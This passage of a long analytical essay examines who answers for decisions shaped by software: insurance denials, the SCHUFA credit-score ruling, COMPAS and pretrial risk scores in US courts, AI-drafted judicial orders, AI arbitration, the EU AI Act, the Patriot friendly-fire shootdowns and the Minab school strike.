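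UnitedHealth's process, as the company describes it, would already satisfy a rule that a physician must make the denial. Such a rule makes a licensed person answerable, but a physician with a long queue can approve a recommended denial in seconds. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna used a system to deny claims in batches at about one per second. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement addresses this problem more directly, but to enforce it, a regulator would need data on how long reviews take and how often physicians disagree with the system.

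Tunheim's reasoning also suggests that state laws of this kind would not protect people in Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules for those plans do require the insurer to consider the patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes, and to have a suitable health professional review any denial made on medical grounds.

### When a score is the decision

European law can treat the software's output as a decision even if a person at another organisation acts on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on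 the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision about her, because the lender had.

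The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the person could be left without an explanation, because the duty to explain would fall on the lender alone, and the lender did not have SCHUFA's formula.

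The judgment makes the company that designed the score answer for it, which is sensible because that company is best placed to explain it. The test's weakness is that SCHUFA's legal position depends on how its customers use the score. The court also did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", a question that could arise wherever people act on scores, including the risk scores that some American judges see before sentencing.

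The GDPR does not protect Medicare patients in Wisconsin, but suppose a German insurer bought nH Predict's forecasts from naviHealth. The software would use personal data to predict something about a patient's health, and losing nursing-home cover is at least as serious as being refused a loan. The outcome under the GDPR would therefore depend on what the insurer's staff did with the forecast.

| Use of the forecast | Is producing it a decision under the SCHUFA test? |
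|---|---|
| Managers discipline staff whose patients stay longer than forecast, as the plaintiffs allege | Almost certainly |
| It helps set the date of a review, and a physician then decides from the medical file | Arguable; depends on how often cover ends at that review |
| Staff use it only to arrange home care and equipment | No |

UnitedHealth's account of its own practice combines the second and third rows. A court could test that account by looking at patients whose own doctors wanted them to stay longer than the tool had predicted. If their cover still nearly always ended on the forecast date, the insurer would struggle to argue that the forecast was only a planning aid. Checking only whether stays ended close to the forecast date would not be enough, because a good forecast would match the real date even if nobody acted on it.

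If the forecast counted as a decision, naviHealth would need one of the exceptions, which the GDPR narrows further for health data. The patient could also ask naviHealth to explain how it used their data to make the forecast. A company normally has a month to answer such a request, but Lokken's cover lasted only about 19 days.

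## Risk scores in criminal courts: State v. Loomis and the pretrial experiments

Like the lenders who bought SCHUFA's scores, American judges often act on a score that someone else has calculated. The score rates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and judges see it before they set bail or pass sentence. In the leading case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it does not determine their decision. Nobody can directly observe whether a judge has kept to that limit, but researchers have measured how much scores and recommendations change judges' decisions across thousands of cases.

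### Eric Loomis's score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still let the judge consider the shooting.

The state's corrections department sent the judge a report that included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. It does this by comparing the defendant with people who have similar histories. Loomis scored high on all three.

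The department had adopted COMPAS in 2012 to help its staff supervise and treat offenders. Its report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as a factor in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

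### What the court allowed

Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report, and that he and Horne had seen the same document. It said a judge could use group data to help reach an individualized sentence if he weighed it with all the other factors. It also found that including sex made the predictions more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex.

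But the court barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may use it to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the "determinative factor". A judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Every report that contains a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings. They tell the judge that:

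- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- Scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

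These limits are hard to apply together. For many defendants the alternative to community supervision is prison, so a judge who uses the score to help rule out supervision is also using it to help choose prison. Horne did this when he ruled out probation.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe even though they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

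### Whether anyone can tell that a score was decisive

A score is decisive if the judge would have passed a different sentence without it. The court relied on Horne's own statement, at a later hearing, that the sentence "would have been exactly the same". Loomis's lawyer also conceded that Loomis would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had not mentioned COMPAS.

Horne may well have been right, given Loomis's record of 12 arrests. But a judge who has already passed sentence has a reason to defend it, and people affected by automation bias may not notice that a machine has influenced them. Suppose a judge would send 50 of 100 defendants to prison without seeing their risk scores, but sends 60 after seeing them. The judge can honestly cite a serious crime and a bad record in all 60 cases. An appeal court reading the files could not tell which ten went to prison because of their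 scores.

So the rule makes the judge accountable for having adequate reasons, but does little to show whether those reasons produced the sentence. It still has some value, because a judge who could cite only the score would be reversed on appeal.

COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge already knows. Horne said that the score "reinforced" his view of Loomis, but if it mostly repeated the same arrests in another form, he was counting them twice. Abrahamson cited research in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted as well as COMPAS did. Without the formula's weights, neither Loomis nor Horne could tell how much new information the score added. Publishing the formula would help with this, though it would not show how much the score had influenced Horne.

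In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool flags as high risk reoffend, and 20% of the others do. If the tool flags 60 of 100 people in one group, 24 of the 56 who do not reoffend are wrongly flagged, or 43%. If it flags 20 of 100 in the other, 8 of the 72 who do not reoffend are wrongly flagged, or 11%. A tool generally cannot equalise both measures in such cases, so somebody has to decide which matters more. In Wisconsin, neither the legislature nor the sentencing judge had made that decision.

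People harmed by a wrong risk score are unlikely to be compensated, whether the score was too high or too low. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial decisions, so a defendant who spends too long in prison because of an inflated score cannot sue the judge. In another case, a New Jersey court released a man who allegedly committed a murder days later. The victim's mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, another risk tool, but in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) a federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a "product" under the state's product liability law.

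### Kentucky: whose mistake is it?

Kentucky's courts provided an unusual test of what influences judges, because the state added a recommendation to a risk score that judges already had. In 2011, court officers phoned judges within 24 hours of an arrest to describe the case, and the judges decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail. The officers could also report the defendant's risk level, which was based on 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. Totals of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high.

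From June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It left the calculation unchanged and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law took effect. Before the law, judges released low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail about 31% of the time. The law raised that rate by 15 percentage points, or about half, while the rate for high-risk defendants barely changed.

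Part of that increase could have come from the score, because the law also made judges consider risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. Before the law, scoring just below the line raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points, and afterwards by 12.7. The 6.2-percentage-point difference is about 40% of the 16% rate at a score of 14. Albright estimated that judges had used risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the other 20% leaves an effect of 30–40% from the recommendation itself.

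Albright argues that this happened because the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can expect criticism, but nobody can show that a person held in jail would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when p × M is greater than q × D. Here p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, and M is how much that failure would hurt the judge. The variable q is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and D is how much the detention would hurt the judge.

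If M is 10, D is 2 and q is 0.5, the judge requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the recommendation halves M to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now goes home without paying, although nobody's estimate of that risk has changed. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*.

Albright had no direct measure of blame, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because departing from it took slightly more effort, or because they respected the legislature's policy. Evidence from elections suggests that criticism matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal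 soon afterwards, while rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

In Kentucky, some authority moved from judges to legislators, who chose the risk score below which the law recommended release without money bail. They set it at 14 points, whereas Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched the judges' existing rate of release. But judges kept most of their authority. After the law took effect, they still required money bail from more than half of the defendants covered by the recommendation.

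### Dane County: the judge with and without the score

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes as the first real-world trial of its kind. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The PSA uses the person's age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history, and its formula is public. A further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, a written promise to return to court.

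Clerks calculated the PSA for everyone but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The early analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the trial's first year. Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did next. The groups with and without the PSA were almost equal in size, and the judge granted 705 signature bonds in each.

Those totals hide some changes in the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge required cash after each kind of recommendation.

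| PSA recommendation | Judge required cash without seeing the PSA | Judge required cash after seeing the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Seeing the PSA increased the judge's rate of agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, and the changes toward and away from cash bail almost cancelled out. The PSA appears to have been decisive, in the sense that *Loomis* forbids at sentencing, for roughly eight in every 100 people it marked for cash bail, but the case files would not show which people those were.

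A court could find out whether a risk score changed a judge's decision by having judges record a provisional decision before they open the score. An appeal court could then see any change and ask for the reason. But a judge who has committed to a decision may be reluctant to revise it, even when the score provides useful information.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the PSA made the judge's decisions more accurate. They treated it as an error to require cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who went on to miss court or commit a crime. Nobody knows how the people who had to pay cash would have behaved on a signature bond. But because the groups were random, each should contain about the same share of people who would have misbehaved. That unknown share cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error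 rate from the other's.

They found no significant improvement. They also estimated that automatically following the PSA would have led to worse decisions than the judge made with or without it, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a great deal since that test.

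The results are interim, and they count both kinds of error equally. A county that considered new crimes far worse than unnecessary bail might prefer the PSA's stricter recommendations. Research on bail judges elsewhere also suggests the opposite, since 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Dane County, though, real authority stayed mostly with the judge, who still rejected about a quarter of the recommendations after seeing them. The judge also had information that the PSA lacked, including a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes details of the defendant's job and family.

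Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The PSA does not use sex as a factor, unlike the tool Loomis objected to. A judge reading the score can still take into account a factor that the formula leaves out.

### Virginia: judges with another aim

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing so that judges could send fewer low-risk, nonviolent offenders to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the effects of the scores in felony cases. They found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

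Part of the explanation is that judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways, especially by being lenient to young defendants. The tool rated young people as riskier because they reoffend more often. But many judges think young people are also less to blame, and a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk. The judges may have predicted reoffending well and still departed from the recommendations because they were also considering blame.

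This means Virginia's judges were using real authority, and it complicates any claim that they should simply follow a more accurate forecast. It also explains why the legislature did not get what it wanted. Kentucky's lawmakers had more influence on judges because they recommended a decision and took some responsibility for it. But Kentucky's judges were setting bail, which is mainly about predicting behaviour over the next few months, while Virginia's were choosing sentences, which are also meant to punish.

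### Judges who signed a machine's mistakes

Generative AI can leave clearer evidence of its influence than a score does. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers spotted errors in them.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. Defence lawyers said his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, according to a letter to the judge from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the defendants' complaints about his order, including that it misquoted the law and named parties who were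 not in the case.

Both judges explained themselves in October, after Grassley wrote to them. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against a rule the judge had previously given staff only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said that an early draft had gone out before the usual checks. Neals called this "human error" and Wingate called it "a lapse in human oversight".

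Neither judge blamed the software, and both accepted responsibility for the accuracy of their orders. But much of their explanation focused on junior staff, and each said he had taken "appropriate" action against them. In their letters, the judges did not explain how a draft with no final review became a court order. An order has legal force because a judge issues it, regardless of who typed it, so the more important failure was in how each judge's office controlled what went out in his name.

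Neals put his ban on generative AI into writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft and attach printed copies of every case it cites. These checks are sensible, but they are better at catching a false quotation than a bad argument that a clerk has copied from a chatbot, so an opinion with accurate citations could still contain reasoning that no judge had worked through.

Senators can question judges but cannot discipline them. Congress can remove a judge only by impeachment. Neither judge reported any penalty. Grassley also asked them to put the faulty orders back on the public record. Wingate declined, saying people might cite his order by mistake, although a copy remained available as an exhibit to a motion. Keeping the original on the docket with a clear notice of withdrawal would have addressed that concern and let the public see what had gone wrong.

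Federal judges received the courts' own interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), it cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends that users verify everything AI produces and reminds them that they are accountable for the result. It leaves each court to decide whether to disclose the use of AI.

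The judiciary also sought comments until February 2026 on a proposed Rule 707, which would regulate machine-generated opinions that a party offers as evidence without an expert to explain them. The rule would not have helped someone in Loomis's position even in federal court, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply at sentencing or bail hearings.

### Arbitrators that the parties choose

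In arbitration, the people in a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. They can also agree to give software a role, whereas no defendant agreed to the use of COMPAS. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes argued only in writing. Both sides must opt in. The software summarises their claims, lets them check the summaries for accuracy, and drafts a decision, called an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

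The parties are the principals and know what they are delegating, which is a good reason to allow more automation than in a criminal court, particularly when a small builder would otherwise spend more on the dispute than it is worth. But the human arbitrator is in a similar position to a physician who signs an AI's prescriptions. If the service is cheap because reviews are quick, the draft may largely determine the decision.

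Mistakes in arbitration are also harder to correct than mistakes in court. American judges can set aside an award for fraud, bias or serious procedural misconduct, or because the arbitrator exceeded their powers, but generally not because the arbitrator got the law or facts wrong. Arbitrators are also usually immune from damages. Parties who agree to an AI-drafted award need to know beforehand how the human will check it, because they may have little chance to object afterwards.

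The parties' consent to delegation matters even when a human signs the decision. In 2025 a video game customer, John LaPaglia, asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award in favour of the games company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. He argued that he had agreed to a decision by a person. If the allegation is true, the arbitrator delegated the job without the parties' permission.

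An award made by an autonomous system without any human arbitrator might be hard to enforce in a country whose courts think only a person can judge a dispute. The US Federal Arbitration Act does not expressly require a human arbitrator, but French law does for domestic arbitration.

### What Europe will require

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" if they are meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they are meant for similar uses in arbitration and other private dispute resolution. Clerical tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not included. The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

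The developer of a high-risk system must test it, document its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and allow effective human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The court that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

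Someone facing a decision with legal effects can also ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would have helped Loomis, because such an explanation covers more than a list of independent reasons. But a judge would still have to describe the score's influence from memory. Logs could record when the judge opened the score, and perhaps whether the decision changed afterwards, but not why it changed.

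Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them for this kind of system until 2 December 2027. A narrower rule, which has applied since February 2025, bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. Whether the ban would cover a score like Loomis's is debatable, because COMPAS draws largely on real convictions and arrests but uses them to predict future crimes.

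## Machines in the decision to fire: the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab strike

In war, the most important checks come before anyone fires, because people killed by a missile cannot appeal as a defendant can after getting a long sentence because of a bad risk score. Software can play very different roles in the decision to fire. The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a mode in which it launches missiles by itself unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed the three people aboard. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps military staff put together lists of targets, which people then approve, but it does not launch weapons. US Central Command was using Maven on 28 February 2026, when two American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people.

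### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had by then worked on Army air defence systems for more than 35 years.

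Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step, and the Army came out of the war confident in the mode. Hawley wrote an unpublished paper in 1992 on the risks of automating air defence, but could not persuade the Army's trainers and developers to be more cautious.

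The Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to the 2003 invasion. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be friendly aircraft. With 400 incoming missiles and the same error rate, only about 1% would be. Letting the system fire makes sense in a mass attack, when operators cannot keep up and almost every alarm is real. In 2003, crews usually faced few missiles and had many friendly aircraft overhead.

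### Two shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet began descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen in the jet.

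The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had no codes loaded for a second kind of identification challenge. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

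According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, so people held formal authority over the shot. But they had a minute to decide and little information from outside the system, so its classification largely determined whether they fired.

Commanders then tried to add a check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but keeping their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

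Central Command's public summary differs from this account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary described two batteries and a command centre that all mistook White's jet for a missile, each making the others more confident, until the centre ordered the launch. Hawley writes that there was no missile, only a false track caused by radar interference, and that the Patriot missile's seeker then found White's F/A-18 nearby. If interference misled both batteries, their agreement was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed to the people watching the screens.

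### Who answered for the shootdowns

Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

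Central Command was probably right not to punish the crews, because a reprimand would have put the tactical director in a moral crumple zone. But it announced no penalty for anyone more senior either. The Defense Science Board wrote that the electronic identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He was right, but when an accident has eight causes, the people responsible for each one can blame the others.

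The military did change how it used Patriot. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that advised against automatic operation. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, went furthest and withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, so each shot needed specific Air Force approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule protected friendly aircraft by largely taking Patriot out of use. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one.

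Hawley doubts that adding a supervisor achieves much without better training. Patriot had long been subject to a requirement for "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. He complains that the Army considered the requirement met if a person was sitting at the console.

### The school in Minab

Most of what the public knows about Minab comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's account, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Other reports say around 120 children died. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have,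 though President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Maven combines more than 150 data sources and sits between incoming intelligence and the later stages of review. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds on average, though staff had prepared the target list beforehand.

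| Stage | What happened | Who could have stopped the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | Walls separated the school from the base by 2017. In 2019 an analyst logged changes at the site, in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Whoever could have passed the note on or linked the systems |
| Later reviews | Reviewers looked at the building again, but the database still called it a military site | The reviewers |
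| Entry into Maven | Staff loaded the site with its old classification | Staff, by checking how old the record was |
| Target list | Work that used to take hours took minutes, and the site emerged as a recommended first-day target | Targeting staff, by looking at recent images |
| Civilian-harm review | None took place | Planners, by asking for one |
| Approval | The site passed. The Pentagon has not published who approved it or what they checked | Lawyers and commanders |
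| Launch | Two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds | Commanders. The launch crew had little reason to question the order |

Civilian-harm specialists map who lives and works around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. The Pentagon had expanded this work after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Review by these specialists was routine but not mandatory, and planners decided not to involve them. One person could not have covered the list anyway. At two hours a target, 1,000 targets would take one specialist 200 ten-hour days and a team of ten 20 days. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

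### How much the software contributed

The outdated record is the first explanation to consider, because every later stage relied on it. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. That is odd, since commercial images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Officials may have had a poor image, or may have looked at a good one without expecting to see a school.

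The analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but the people choosing targets seem never to have received the note, so reporters have not established that the military ignored a warning that year. The later reviews are harder to excuse, because people were looking at the building and its classification still did not change.

The case against Maven rests on the officials' account that some people at Central Command relied on it too heavily and assumed it would flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they assumed this. George McGee made a similar assumption in Key Largo when he expected his Tesla to stop for a parked car. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own.

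A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said that users' expectations of such tools often come to differ from the contract. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and the feature has reportedly caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, but this does not show that Palantir had promised one or that it would have caught this error.

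On this evidence, it would be wrong to say that AI bombed the school. The school would probably not have been on the list without the bad record. Slower human work without Maven might have caught the mistake, but people had already missed it for years. Maven probably contributed by letting a small staff process a very long list quickly, and by giving some of them the impression that something else was checking it. The administration chose the pace, and Hegseth cut the people whose job was to look for civilians.

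A developer can also try to limit how the military uses its software. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic asked for contractual assurances that its chatbot, Claude, would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk. But an assurance about fully autonomous weapons would not cover a strike like the one on Minab, because people approved the targets.

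Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the Pentagon's investigation in March and promised Congress transparency in May. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had still not released its findings, leaving Congress with no official account to question.

### The duty to check

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies whatever tools an army uses. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises. As precautions, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes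 apparent that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not done everything feasible at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights.

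What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A battery crew with a missile apparently a minute away cannot do much. But the United States chose when to start this war, and the school had operated openly as a school for years. Planners could reply that they had to hit many targets at once before Iran could respond, which is a legitimate military concern. That concern explains why they needed a long list, but not why they couldn't check it against recent images before the first day.

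The protocol also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not being used for military purposes. This rule protects a school only if someone doubts its military use. An old database entry that lists the building as a military facility removes that doubt, and software may remove it more thoroughly by presenting the entry in a tidy list of recommendations.

### Why a war crime is hard to prove

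A state can break the rule on precautions without any individual having committed a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, and someone who honestly believes a school is a barracks does not intend to attack a school. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for a similar crime. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, as an indiscriminate attack. To convict, a court would need a higher standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, against a particular defendant.

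That defendant is hard to identify in the Minab strike. The 2019 analyst noticed the changes but did not choose the target. The targeting staff apparently trusted the database, or trusted Maven to flag errors in it. Whoever approved the strike could say they trusted the staff, and the launch crew could say they trusted the order. A prosecutor cannot combine what each of them knew and attribute it all to one person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that a weapon that chooses its own targets could leave nobody to blame, but a long chain of people can come close to the same result.

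Command responsibility looks like the answer, because it makes commanders liable for what happens below them. It has three main requirements:

- The commander had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime.
- The commander knew about the crime or, under the court's statute, should have known. Other tribunals have asked instead whether the commander had information that put them on notice.
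- The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime or to have the offenders punished.

The first requirement is the hardest to meet here. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, none of them committed a crime, and there is no crime for the commander to be responsible for. Software cannot meet the requirement either, because a program is not a subordinate who can commit a crime.

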